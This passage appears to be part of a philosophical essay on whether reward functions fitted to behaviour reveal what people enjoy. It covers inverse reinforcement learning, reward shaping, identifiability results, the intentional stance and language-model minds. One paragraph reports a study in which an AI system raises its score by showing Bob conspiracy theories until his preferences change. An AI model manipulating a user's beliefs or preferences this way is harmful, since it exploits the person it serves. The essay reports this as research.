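Engineers often need rewards that depend on past events as well as the current state. Gaon and Brafman (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, give the example of a robot that should earn a reward for bringing coffee only if somebody has asked for it and hasn't yet received it. *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (2020) suggests that such tasks may be more common in practice than Markov ones, and represents the relevant history with a finite-state machine.

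The number of states this repair needs depends on how much the agent has to remember. Suppose the reader chooses between two genres every day for 30 days. If she only dislikes having the same genre two days running, the repair needs 59 states instead of 30. If her preferences can depend on the whole sequence of books, it needs more than a billion. That number roughly doubles with each additional day, and an agent that has to learn what to do in each state will never visit most of them.

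The repair also makes it easier to fit a reward to any behavior. If the state may include any amount of history, the observer can add "having just come from home" back to Carl's café state, and then a reward function fits his circuit. So the memory a fitted reward needs should count against it, just as its length does.

It may even change what the reward is about. In the repaired weekend, neither crime nor romance has a score of its own. The reward function fits someone who enjoys variety, so citing it as evidence that she enjoys crime novels would be misleading.

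### Values that don't fit one number

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang to argue that the completeness axiom excludes values that cannot be compared, such as happiness and justice. It may also exclude pairs of ordinary experiences, such as a walk on the beach and breakfast. Chang remarks that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length.

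Incomparability is different from indifference. Suppose someone can't rank an evening with a novel against an evening with her father. If she were indifferent, adding a free box of chocolates to the novel should make her prefer it. But she may still be unable to rank the two, even though she would rather have the novel with the chocolates than without them. No assignment of numbers can represent these preferences. Two numbers are equal if neither is higher, so the evening with her father would have to score the same as the novel both with and without the chocolates.

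The usual reply is that a single number can combine several values. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) quotes Silver and colleagues as saying that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and disputes this. Bowling and colleagues consider an autonomous taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. The taxi will drive at some speed, so its designers have to strike a balance whether or not they write down any weights. This shows that an agent must trade its values off in practice, but not that there was a correct rate of exchange before somebody chose one.

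For a fitted reward, it may be enough that the reader does spend each evening somewhere. If she sees her father on about half of her evenings, an observer can treat her choice as random, with better options somewhat more likely. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) derives a reward function from axioms for choices of this sort. In the standard formula, two options with equal scores each have a probability of 50%, and raising one option's score by 0.1 raises its probability to about 52.5%. If the chocolates are worth 0.1, the observer would need more than four years of evenings to detect their effect reliably. So a fitted reward can describe her behaviour quite well, even though it scores the novel and her father equally and she has made no such judgement.

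A value that takes absolute priority is a harder case for the reply. Suppose a novel is worth 10, television is worth 2 and a fatal accident is worth −1,000,000. Someone with these values should accept a risk of death of up to about 8 in a million to get the novel instead of watching television. A larger finite penalty lowers the acceptable risk but never to zero. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows that someone who refuses every such risk violates continuity. Her preferences need two numbers. The first ranks options by safety, and the second matters only when two options are equally safe. Few people live like this, though. Even someone who says safety comes first accepts a small risk of death for a novel when she crosses a road to reach a bookshop.

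Goals with a limit attached can violate independence instead. Suppose a reader wants as much enjoyment as possible, provided that her expected spending is no more than $10. A free library book gives her 2 points of enjoyment, and a $20 hardback gives her 10. The hardback exceeds her limit, so she prefers the library book. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether she gets the book she chose or no book. With the hardback, her expected spending is $10 and her expected enjoyment is 5. With the library book, her expected enjoyment is 1. She now prefers the hardback, although we changed both options in the same way, by adding a 50% chance of getting no book.

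Bowling and colleagues object that goals of this kind make the right choice depend on things that might have happened but didn't. Once the coin has landed and the reader is in the shop, her plan requires her to buy a hardback she would have had to refuse if nobody had tossed a coin. The objection seems fair if she is meant to be an ideal reasoner, but less clearly so if she is meant to describe a real person, since people do keep to budgets in roughly this way.

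One could allow rewards with several components. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, including the two mixed weekends, some such reward picks out that set. But because such a reward exists for every set, we learn no more about the reader from its existence than from assigning a reward of 1 to whatever she does.

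## How many reward functions fit the same behaviour?

If we allow enough memory, almost anything a person does fits some reward function. But many reward functions fit her behaviour equally well and imply different tastes, so it is hard for an observer to tell what she enjoys.

Inverse reinforcement learning takes somebody's choices and looks for a reward function that would make those choices optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). According to a review, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they had two uses in mind. Psychologists could use the method to model how people and animals learn, and engineers could use the resulting reward function to build an agent that behaves well in the same domain.

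Ng and Russell also saw that the problem has far too many solutions. Suppose we give a score of 0 to everything the bookshop reader could do. Every evening then has a return of 0, so no evening is better than any other. Her trip to the bookshop is optimal, but so is everything else she could do, including watching television.

Their remedy was to choose the reward function that separates the observed policy from its rivals by as much as possible. In a simple version, we could limit all scores to between 0 and 10 and choose the ones that make the trip beat television by the widest margin. Television then gets 0, and the novel and the walk to the shop get 10 each. This rules out the zero reward, but it scores the walk as highly as the novel, and nothing the reader did suggests that she enjoys them equally.

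### Moving reward from the novel to the shop

Engineers use the term "reward shaping" for extra rewards that guide a slow learner towards its goal. Careless shaping can backfire. A robot that earns a point for every step towards a door may step back and forth all day. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell identified a kind of shaping that is always safe. We pick any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, with a potential of 0 wherever the interaction ends. We then change the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a as follows:

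r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see why this leaves the best policy unchanged, consider any sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … The extra rewards add this much to its return:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and later terms cancel in the same way, leaving only −Φ(s₀). (If the sequence never ends, discounting shrinks the leftover term to zero.) Every plan that starts from s₀ therefore loses the same amount, Φ(s₀), so the ranking of plans doesn't change.

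The reader's original rewards were 2 for television, 0 for going to the bookshop and 10 for the novel, with γ = 0.9. If we give the bookshop a potential of 5 and everything else a potential of 0, the trip earns 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and the novel earns 10 − 5 = 5. The whole plan is still worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9. Other potentials give other rewards:

| Potential at home | Potential at the bookshop | Television | Going to the bookshop | Novel | Return from the trip | A natural description of her |
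|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 9 | She enjoys novels |
| 0 | 5 | 2 | 4.5 | 5 | 9 | She enjoys bookshops and novels about equally |
| 0 | 10 | 2 | 9 | 0 | 9 | She enjoys bookshops and is indifferent to novels |
| 9 | 10 | −7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | She enjoys nothing and dislikes television |

In every row, the trip scores 7 points more than television, so all four reward functions lead to the same choices. But "I enjoy good novels" is true under the first two and false under the last two.

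Giving her more options in the shop doesn't by itself rule out the claim that she is indifferent to novels. Suppose she could also leave without a book, which the original reward function scores at 0, but never does. Someone who makes that claim can keep the 0 for reading and score leaving empty-handed at −10, as the same potential requires.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any change to a reward function, other than shaping of this kind or multiplication by a positive number, can alter which policy is best in some environment.

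Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows that the ambiguity affects learners too. Suppose one agent receives shaping rewards, and another doesn't but starts with correspondingly higher estimates of what its actions are worth. The two make identical updates as they learn, and for a broad class of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable. So even someone who had watched the reader since childhood might be unable to tell whether she finds bookshops rewarding or began life expecting good things there.

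For many purposes, this ambiguity doesn't matter. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that an engineer who wants a good policy for the same environment can use any reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. But it matters to anyone who wants to know what the reader enjoys, or what she would do if the shop stopped selling novels.

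### Learning from her lapses

So far the reader has been perfectly consistent. Let w be the reward for the walk to the shop, n the reward for the novel and t the reward for television. Her behaviour gives us a single inequality, w + 0.9n > t, so n could be −10 if w is large enough.

We learn more if she sometimes lapses. In the standard formula for noisy choice, each point of difference in value multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so a gap of 7 points means that she watches television about once every 1,100 evenings. An observer with enough patience could count the evenings and work back to the gap. The inequality becomes an equation:

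w + 0.9n − t = 7

This eliminates the zero reward, under which she would choose at random. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* says the popularity of the constant-reward example has given people the wrong impression that rewards can never be identified. But we still have one equation with three unknowns, and all four rows of the table satisfy that equation.

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show how this generalises. With n states and k actions in each, a reward function consists of nk numbers. The probabilities of the actions in each state must add up to 1, so a policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state. They prove that for any value function we choose, exactly one reward function is consistent with both it and the observed policy. For example, we could set the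 value of being in the bookshop to 3, or to 300, and then calculate rewards to match.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this ambiguity remains however rich the data are. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a version of this result that also covers continuous states and actions. It shows that two reward functions fit the same behaviour exactly when they differ only by shaping or by the scores they give to events that never occur.

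One response is to pick a single reward function from each family by convention, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) does. Conventions are useful for statistics, but we can't use them to find out what the reader enjoys. If we stipulate that t = 2, setting w = 0 gives n = 10 and the conclusion that she loves novels, while setting n = 0 instead gives w = 9 and the conclusion that she loves bookshops.

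We could instead assume that few things are rewarding. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses assumptions of this sort to narrow the set of candidates. In a large problem, that may be enough to leave only one. Here it leaves three equally simple candidates, because the equation holds with only one non-zero reward if n is about 7.8, w is 7 or t is −7.

### A reader who may be irrational

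All these results assume that we know how the reader turns rewards into choices, either by maximising her return or by coming close to it with errors that follow a known formula. But people procrastinate, forget things and misjudge risks. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) ask what an observer could learn about an agent's reward function without assuming that the agent is rational.

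They describe an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner, the procedure that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and biases. A pair is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that for every policy π and reward function R, there is a planner p that makes (p, R) compatible with π. The one-line proof is to let p be the planner that outputs π whatever the reward function.

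Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function at all. Each of these pairs, for example, fits the bookshop reader perfectly:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Maximises return | 2 for television, 0 for the trip, 10 for the novel |
| Minimises return | −2 for television, 0 for the trip, −10 for the novel |
| Follows her routine whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each step of her routine, 0 for anything else |
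| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each step of her routine, 0 for anything else |

The reader who minimises her return hates novels. She values the trip at −9 and television at −2, and she picks the trip because she always chooses the option she values less. An assistant that believed this account and wanted to help her would hide her books.

Mindermann and Armstrong argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out these alternatives. They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Applying the planner to the reward function in any compatible pair gives the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The three pairs at the bottom of the table are easy to construct from the policy, so they are about as simple as any compatible pair can be.

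In the town with 1,000 junctions, "she maximises return, with 10 for reaching the bookshop" was much shorter than a list of the reader's turns. But the rival account doesn't need the list. It can be "she takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with 1 for each turn on the shortest route to the bookshop", which is only a little longer than the sensible account. The account on which she minimises return adds even less length, just two minus signs.

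For real people, Mindermann and Armstrong think that simplicity favours the silly pairs. A sensible pair has to specify how large each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair would have to state how much of each price was a mistake. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Some participants changed their minds when two psychologists presented arguments about the rational answer to a gambling puzzle. If a sensible pair includes verdicts like these, it contains information that the policy doesn't, so it will be longer.

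They offer this part as a conjecture, and it is less convincing than the rest. If people's choices come from something like a planner working on a reward function, the shortest description of their behaviour might well include both, as it does in the town. But even then, simplicity would give us only a slight reason to prefer the account in which the reader loves novels to its mirror image.

More observation can't distinguish someone who maximises R from someone who minimises −R either, because the two act identically in every possible environment. The definition of a fitted reward excludes the minimiser by stipulation, since it requires a function that the agent's behaviour would maximise. As a result, it treats mistakes as preferences. If the reader forgets that the shop is closed on Mondays and walks there on a Monday, the fitted reward has to give her points for the walk.

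Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They note that we judge each other's preferences and mistakes all the time, and often agree. We must therefore already share such assumptions, although nobody has written them all down.

### Watching her in different circumstances

If we assume a planner, we can narrow down the reward function by varying the agent's circumstances. Cao and colleagues prove that observing a noisy agent's behaviour under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, is usually enough to determine its reward function up to an additive constant.

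The bookshop example shows how. Suppose we also observe the reader in a period when her discount factor is 0.5, and that she now watches television about once every 21 evenings. That corresponds to a gap of 3 points, which gives us a second equation:

w + 0.5n − t = 3

Subtracting it from w + 0.9n − t = 7 leaves 0.4n = 4, so n = 10 and she does enjoy novels. If she had been indifferent to novels and had enjoyed the shop, the gap would have stayed at 7 despite her impatience.

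We can't directly make someone less patient, but Murphy interprets the discount as a chance that the interaction ends, so we could instead watch what she does on evenings when the shop often closes before she reaches the till. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) show that an experimenter who can rearrange the environment at will needs only a small number of well-chosen experiments to recover the reward function as fully as is theoretically possible.

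These methods require the observer to see the right variety of circumstances. Otherwise, the rewards she infers can be badly wrong when circumstances change, as Skalse and colleagues show. Suppose a reader buys surprise parcels, each equally likely to contain a novel or a cookbook. Rewards of 10 for a novel and 0 for a cookbook give a parcel an average of 5, but so do 5 and 5, or 0 and 10. Her purchases depend only on the average, so they fit all three. If the seller switches to nine cookbooks for every novel, a parcel is worth 1, 5 or 9, depending on which rewards were right. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the consequences of an action change, then for any average reward, some reward function fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives the action that average after the change. The proof assumes that rewards can vary with the outcome of a step, which is natural to allow, since the reader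 presumably cares which book is in the parcel.

Some recent papers aim for less than recovering the true reward function. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a proof that data from several sufficiently different environments can guarantee good performance in a new one, even if they don't fully determine the reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, accept that the rewards that fit may imply different policies in a new setting, and propose a kind of average. For games, *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for a reward function that approximately preserves how one player responds to another. All of these could be useful to an engineer, but an average of "she enjoys novels" and "she enjoys bookshops" may not describe what anyone values.

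The assumption about the planner also remains a weak point. Skalse and Abate write in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the models most researchers use are all much simpler than the real relationship between human preferences and behaviour. For example, someone might plan every morning to go to the bookshop but stay in every evening and watch television. If we assume that her errors are random, we will conclude that she prefers television, but if we assume that she gives too much weight to immediate rewards, we may conclude that she prefers novels. Some researchers estimate such biases together with preferences, but they have to decide beforehand which biases to look for.

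### Asking her

We could also stop watching and ask. Skalse and colleagues work out what an observer could learn from several kinds of evidence with unlimited data:

| Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The choices of a perfectly rational agent | Any reward function with the same best actions |
| How often a noisy agent takes each action | Shaping, and how reward divides among the possible outcomes of a step |
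| How often someone prefers one complete course of events to another | Shaping that gives every starting state the same potential |
| A perfectly consistent ranking of fragments of events | At least the scale, and in some environments almost everything except order and sign |
| How often someone prefers one fragment to another | Nothing, except rewards for steps that are impossible |

We can't learn whether the reader enjoys novels, bookshops or both by asking her to compare complete evenings, because an evening at the bookshop has a return of 9 and an evening of television has a return of 2 in all three cases. Asking about fragments of an evening is more useful. We could ask whether she would rather walk to the bookshop, with nothing to follow, or watch television. The walk is worth 0 if she enjoys only novels and 9 if she enjoys only bookshops, while television is worth 2 in both cases.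 We could also ask her to compare reading a novel with nothing at all, which would supply the natural zero that her choices between books lack.

We can learn more from these comparisons if she makes mistakes. If she never errs, we learn only which of two fragments she prefers, but if she errs more often when the options are close, we can also infer how much she prefers it. Skalse and colleagues caution that this inference depends heavily on the exact form of the errors. It also depends on her judging each fragment by itself, and Marklund and colleagues observed that people who compare short stretches of behaviour tend to think about what happens next. If we ask the reader about a walk to the bookshop with nothing after it, she may well picture the novel anyway, and we would wrongly conclude that she enjoys the walk.

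Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem also applies if we ask her what she values. Her answer is one more piece of behaviour, and to interpret it we have to assume that she tries to tell the truth and more or less succeeds.

In practice, we would probably decide that the reader enjoys novels because we already know a lot about people. De Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin would not want a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never met the cousin or seen how he behaves around scorpions. He infers it from other things that almost everyone wants, such as health. Similarly, we can draw on the fact that many people like novels and few value walking to shops for its own sake. But this kind of inference relies on knowing what other people enjoy, which somebody had to work out without its help.

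### Beliefs and moods

Both watching and asking assume there is one fixed reward function to find. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In the paper's model, a person's reward function depends on her "cognitive state", which includes anything that affects how she evaluates events, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions.

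A reward function learned from someone's evaluations therefore contains more than her tastes. If the reader rates novels in the week after a funeral, the scores may reflect her grief. If she gives a thriller a low score because she wrongly believes that the author stole the plot, the score reflects that belief and will change when she learns the truth. The method of two discount factors has the same problem, because it assumes that only her patience differs between the two periods. Whatever made her impatient may also have changed how much she enjoys reading.

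Carroll and colleagues show what can happen when a system maximises evaluations like these. In their example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He objects at first and scores the experience at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later exposure at 100. Over three or more steps, a system that maximises the total of the scores Bob gives at each step does best by converting him. Before the conversion, Bob would have wanted the system never to show him such material, even if he became a conspiracy theorist. Afterwards, he would want the system always to show it. Bob's reward functions before and after the conversion recommend opposite policies, and each accurately describes him at the time.

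## Can a description of behaviour stay silent about cognition?

Suppose an observer has found a reward function that fits the reader's choices and gives novels a high score. On the descriptive reading, "I enjoy good novels" is then true of her, whatever goes on in her head. The argument for this reading has three premises:

- The testing premise: what counts for or against the sentence is what the speaker chooses, including what she would choose in other circumstances.
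- The fitting premise: a fitted reward captures those choices.
- The nothing-more premise: a sentence commits the speaker only to what could count for or against it.

Someone who says "I enjoy good novels" therefore implies that her choices follow a pattern that a reward function can describe, but implies nothing about the thinking that produces them.

The argument fails without its last premise, which people often leave unstated. A doctor tests for fever with a thermometer, but "he has a fever" is a claim about the patient's body.

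The snob, who enjoys a romance she would never have chosen, is a problem for the testing premise. A defender can count her smiles as behaviour too, or can restrict the argument to "want". Either way, the argument resembles respected ones in economics and philosophy.

### Preferences without psychology

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to rebuild the theory of consumer demand without assuming that buyers have a quantity of satisfaction, called utility, in their heads. He instead assumed that purchases meet a condition now called the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this condition, a buyer who picks one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another never picks the second when she could afford the first.

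Suppose a novel and a cookbook cost $10 each, and the reader has $10 to spend each day. If she buys the novel on Monday and the cookbook on Friday, at the same prices, she violates the axiom. If the novel had gone up to $15 by Friday, she wouldn't have violated it, because she could no longer afford the novel. So her purchases can show that the theory is false of her, without anyone asking how she felt. No purchase could contradict a reward function that assigns 1 to whatever she does.

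In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) used this approach to defend standard economics against colleagues who wanted to revise it using psychology and brain research. They argued that economic models make no assumptions about the brain, so no finding about the brain can refute them. A critical blog post at Econlib (2006) grants the core of the argument, with the analogy that a study of cats can't disprove a theorem about prime numbers. By the same logic, a brain scan showing that Beth never compares her options would not refute the claim that she prefers novels to television.

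This supports the descriptive reading less than it seems to. Gul and Pesendorfer treat a utility function as an index of what somebody chooses, and they don't claim that it measures her happiness. They can keep psychology out because "utility" is a technical term that economists may define as they like, whereas "enjoy" is an ordinary word that already has a meaning.

Whether economists really manage without psychology is also disputed. *How mindless is standard economics really?* argues that a theory based only on choice is incomplete, because standard economics has content that no general choice procedure could reveal. If so, economists already have a use for evidence other than choices.

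### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a similar view about ordinary words such as "believe" and "want". He described three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. We can calculate what its circuits will do (the physical stance), assume that it will work as its designers intended (the design stance), or treat it as a rational agent that knows the rules and wants to win, and predict that it will make a good move (the intentional stance). On his view, to have beliefs and desires is simply to be a system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in detail from the intentional stance. Philosophers call this kind of view interpretationism.

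Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, recommends the intentional stance for AI agents. He agrees with sceptics that calculators and compilers have no goals of their own, but when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do.

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) argues that a pattern is real if we can use it to describe the data more briefly than by listing them point by point. By that standard, desires can be real rather than a convenient fiction. The reader in the town with 1,000 junctions shows such a pattern, since a map and "10 for reaching the bookshop" replace a list of 1,000 turns.

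In an earlier essay, Dennett imagined Martians who can use physics alone to predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders shares. They would still miss something if they didn't see that countless other movements, by him or by someone else, would have had the same effect on the market. Similarly, if workmen close the high street, our reader takes the back lane, and if the shop moves, she walks to the new address. The reward function covers all these cases, and this is a fact about her that would hold even if nobody had written the function down.

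Dennett accepted that two observers might find different patterns in the same person and make somewhat different predictions, with no deeper fact to settle which was right. Since many reward functions fit the same behaviour, he would have to say this about some disputes over whether someone likes novels or bookshops. He still thought a system's internal workings were relevant. When the intentional stance works for a complicated system, he said, we try to interpret some of its internal states as representations. But on his view this interpretation comes afterwards, and the system's desires don't depend on what we find.

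### Tuna, anchovies and the fitting premise

Ben, who takes a can of anchovies because he thinks it contains tuna, is a counterexample to the fitting premise as it stands. A reward function that scores anchovies highly matches what he did, but it would wrongly predict that he would still take the can if somebody corrected the label.

The natural reply is to fit beliefs to the behaviour along with the reward function. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that if someone's preferences among actions satisfy certain axioms of rationality, she behaves as if she were maximising expected utility under a particular set of beliefs. So we can describe Ben as giving tuna a high score and believing that the can contains it.

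Saying that an agent "believes" something doesn't necessarily make a claim about its cognition, because we can also use the word to describe its behaviour. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that it may be possible to assign a utility function and a set of beliefs even to an agent that acts completely at random. Such an agent doesn't need to know anything about the world.

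Levine's survey gives another example of how much the fit leaves open. In active inference, a theory from neuroscience, an agent has a "goal distribution" instead of a utility function. This distribution assigns a probability to each thing the agent might observe, and the agent tries to avoid observations that are surprising under it. For example, an agent whose goal distribution is concentrated on a body temperature of 37°C finds being cold surprising, so it puts on a coat.

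The surprise of an observation with probability g is −log g. For the reader, an evening at the bookshop scored 9 and an evening of television 2. Suppose we replace these scores with a goal distribution that gives the bookshop evening a probability of about 0.9991 and the television evening about 0.0009. Television is then more surprising by 7, the same as the gap between the scores, so a mind that minimises surprise would make the same choice as a mind that maximises return. The two can differ when there is something to learn, because a mind using active inference also values information for its own sake. But the same reward function summarises both minds' behaviour over a wide range of choices.

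When we fit beliefs as well as a reward function, a choice can test a claim about enjoyment only in combination with claims about beliefs. Levine imagines a drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map mislabels a highway as the delivery address. Someone who saw only the pizza in the road could blame either the drone's goal or its map. With Ben, we can open the can and see whether he still wants it. This test assumes that he recognises an anchovy when he sees one, which is hardly controversial. The fitting premise still holds if we change it to say that a reward function and a set of beliefs together capture the choices.

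### The stoics and the testing premise

In *Brains and Behavior* (1963), the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a community of "super-spartans". They feel pain as we do and dislike it as much, but the adults have trained themselves never to wince, groan or cry out. He then imagined people who also won't admit to being in pain. If such people are possible, pain can't be a pattern of behaviour.

In the case of enjoyment, we can imagine a woman whose sect forbids fiction. She would enjoy novels if she read them, but she never opens one and denies that they tempt her.

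A defender of the descriptive reading can point out that the testing premise covers what she would do in other circumstances. Suppose a novel scores 10 for her and breaking the sect's rule scores −50. Reading the novel then totals −40, so she stays away from the library. If the sect dropped its rule, the −50 would disappear and she would go. Her behaviour across both situations fits a reward function that gives novels a high score, although her actual behaviour never shows that score.

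This handles the first group of stoics better than the second. If the woman's commitment is so deep that no event in her life would remove it, we can still ask what she would do without it. But we would have to imagine a considerably different mind, and that mind's choices might not show what she enjoyed. Putnam suggested that scientists might discover the stoics' hidden pain by decoding their brain activity. If that would count as a discovery, something other than behaviour can test a claim about feelings, and the testing premise is false for the stoics.

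Tying a mental state to behaviour is much safer for wanting than for pain. It is hard even to describe someone who wants to read novels but wouldn't pick one up in any circumstances, however private and free of consequences. Putnam's stoics, who feel pain but never show it, want the pain to stop, but they want to keep to their code more.

### The lookup table and the nothing-more premise

Beth's routine has two entries, one for home and one for the bookshop. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a much larger table. Programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place in, say, an hour. Whenever somebody types a remark, a machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. The machine would converse as intelligently as a person, but Block argued that it has no more intelligence than a toaster, and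 that the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers.

Suppose we build a table that lists what a reader of novels would do in every circumstance she could meet. Her reward function fits the table as well as it fits her. If we still refuse to say that the table enjoys novels, or even wants them, we must think that those words describe more than a pattern of behaviour.

Dennett and others have replied that nobody could build such a table. Suppose each of the reader's evenings can take ten forms, and what she does may depend on all the evenings so far. A table for 30 evenings then needs about 10³⁰ entries, while a human brain has at most roughly 10¹⁵ connections between neurons. Anything that behaves this flexibly and fits inside a skull must therefore work out its responses in a way that needs less storage.

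Block accepted that the machine was physically impossible, but his point was about meaning, and for that a conceivable machine is enough. The reply still matters, but it helps the descriptive reading less than its defenders might hope. If it is right, an observer can infer from flexible behaviour and a limit on size that the reader isn't using a table. So even if "I enjoy good novels" implies nothing about her cognition, the behaviour that makes it true may imply quite a lot.

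In *Mentalism versus Behaviourism in Economics* (2016), Franz Dietrich and Christian List reject the premise that preferences are nothing more than summaries of choice. They argue that economists who accept it confuse the evidence for a theory with its content. Physicists test claims about electrons by reading instruments, but the claims are still about electrons. Our best theories of choice likewise refer to preferences and beliefs, so Dietrich and List think we should treat preferences as real mental states. That doesn't turn economics into brain science, since different brains could realise the same preference in different ways.

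The best reply is that physicists have good reason to believe in electrons, because many independent kinds of evidence point to the same particle with the same properties. A reward function fitted to choices rests on only one kind of evidence. When researchers add other kinds, such as facial expressions and ratings of pleasure, the results don't always agree with the choices. Until they do, an economist may reasonably prefer to claim less about cognition.

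But this is a reason to be careful about what we assert. It doesn't show that people who talk about enjoyment mean nothing beyond choice, and the fever example suggests that the nothing-more premise is false as a general rule about meaning. So the argument doesn't establish that the descriptive reading captures what people ordinarily mean. We can still choose to use words that way, as economists did with "utility", and say that we are doing so.

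### Can a summary explain anything?

People often explain what they do by saying "because I enjoy it". A reader might explain her trips to the bookshop this way. If "I enjoy it" only summarises her behaviour, it is hard to see how her enjoyment could explain the trips.

Murayama and Jach (2025), in *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*, make this complaint about their own field, psychology. One of their examples is the "need for competence", which psychologists use to explain why people explore their surroundings and persist in learning. They object that this need is a black box, because it is defined by the behaviour it is supposed to generate and does not explain how that behaviour comes about. Worse, researchers may think the question is settled and stop looking.

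They sketch an alternative in which the learner treats information as a reward. It notices a gap in its knowledge, estimates how rewarding the missing information would be and looks for it. Finding it makes the learner value similar information more, and the new knowledge makes it aware of new gaps, so it keeps looking. Such a learner behaves as if it needed competence, although no part of it represents that need.

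The sketch also separates two behaviours that the label combines. Exploration comes from the rewarding value of information, whereas long engagement with a subject comes from the feedback loop, in which knowledge exposes more gaps. Knowing what produces a behaviour would help a teacher who wanted to improve one of these, or a friend who wanted to help the compulsive reader stop.

Murayama and Jach don't claim that motivational labels are circular or useless, and they grant that a label can predict behaviour outside the original observations and cover many kinds of behaviour. A reward function fitted to the reader's evenings can do this too, if it correctly predicts that she will look for a bookshop when her flight is delayed. They also admit that their alternative still includes something like a motive, since the learner tends to seek whatever information it finds rewarding. Scarantino (2025),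 in *Motivational constructs*, rejects their critique more thoroughly and argues that motives are real and have causal power.

On the descriptive reading, "She enjoys novels" can therefore explain her behaviour by connecting what she does at the bookshop, at the airport and with her library card. It also rules out the suggestion that she goes to the shop to get out of the rain. But it doesn't identify a cause inside her. Anyone who means "because I enjoy it" as a report of such a cause has moved to the realist reading.

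### What a chatbot wants

Language models have made the dispute practical, because people can talk with them at length and still disagree about whether the models have minds. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have used interpretationism to examine what ChatGPT wants.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, use the approach to solve a puzzle about reference. A language model can invent a new name and use it for something that no earlier text had named. The name's reference is hard to explain if the model, like a photocopier, only passes on meaning that people put into its training text, but easy to explain if the model has intentions. According to interpretationism, the model has intentions if the hypothesis that it does explains its behaviour well, and no particular internal state has to correspond to each intention. Lederman and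 Mahowald stress that very simple creatures could have attitudes in this sense, and that having them doesn't require consciousness.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reply that language models can't plausibly have the kinds of intentions that literal meaning requires. On their view, a chatbot that produces the words "I enjoy good novels" has said nothing that could be true or false.

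In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) hold that having a mind requires both internal representations and stable dispositions to act. They argue that language models meet key conditions from several philosophical theories of representation. They find the evidence for stable dispositions inconclusive, although the models' behaviour in games is suggestive. Interpretationism therefore does not automatically imply that machines have minds. If a chatbot praises novels in one conversation and disparages them in the next, there may be no overall pattern for a reward function to fit.

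*Tools, Agents, and Sycophantic Things* avoids this problem by applying the intentional stance to one conversation at a time, without assuming that a single self persists between conversations. A fitted reward would then describe the chatbot as it behaves in one conversation, which is a much smaller claim than "ChatGPT enjoys novels".

We also can't settle the matter by looking inside first. Suppose researchers label an internal state a desire because it works as a desire should in their experiments. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* questions whether such labels hold up outside the experiments, and argues that researchers have to study behaviour first.

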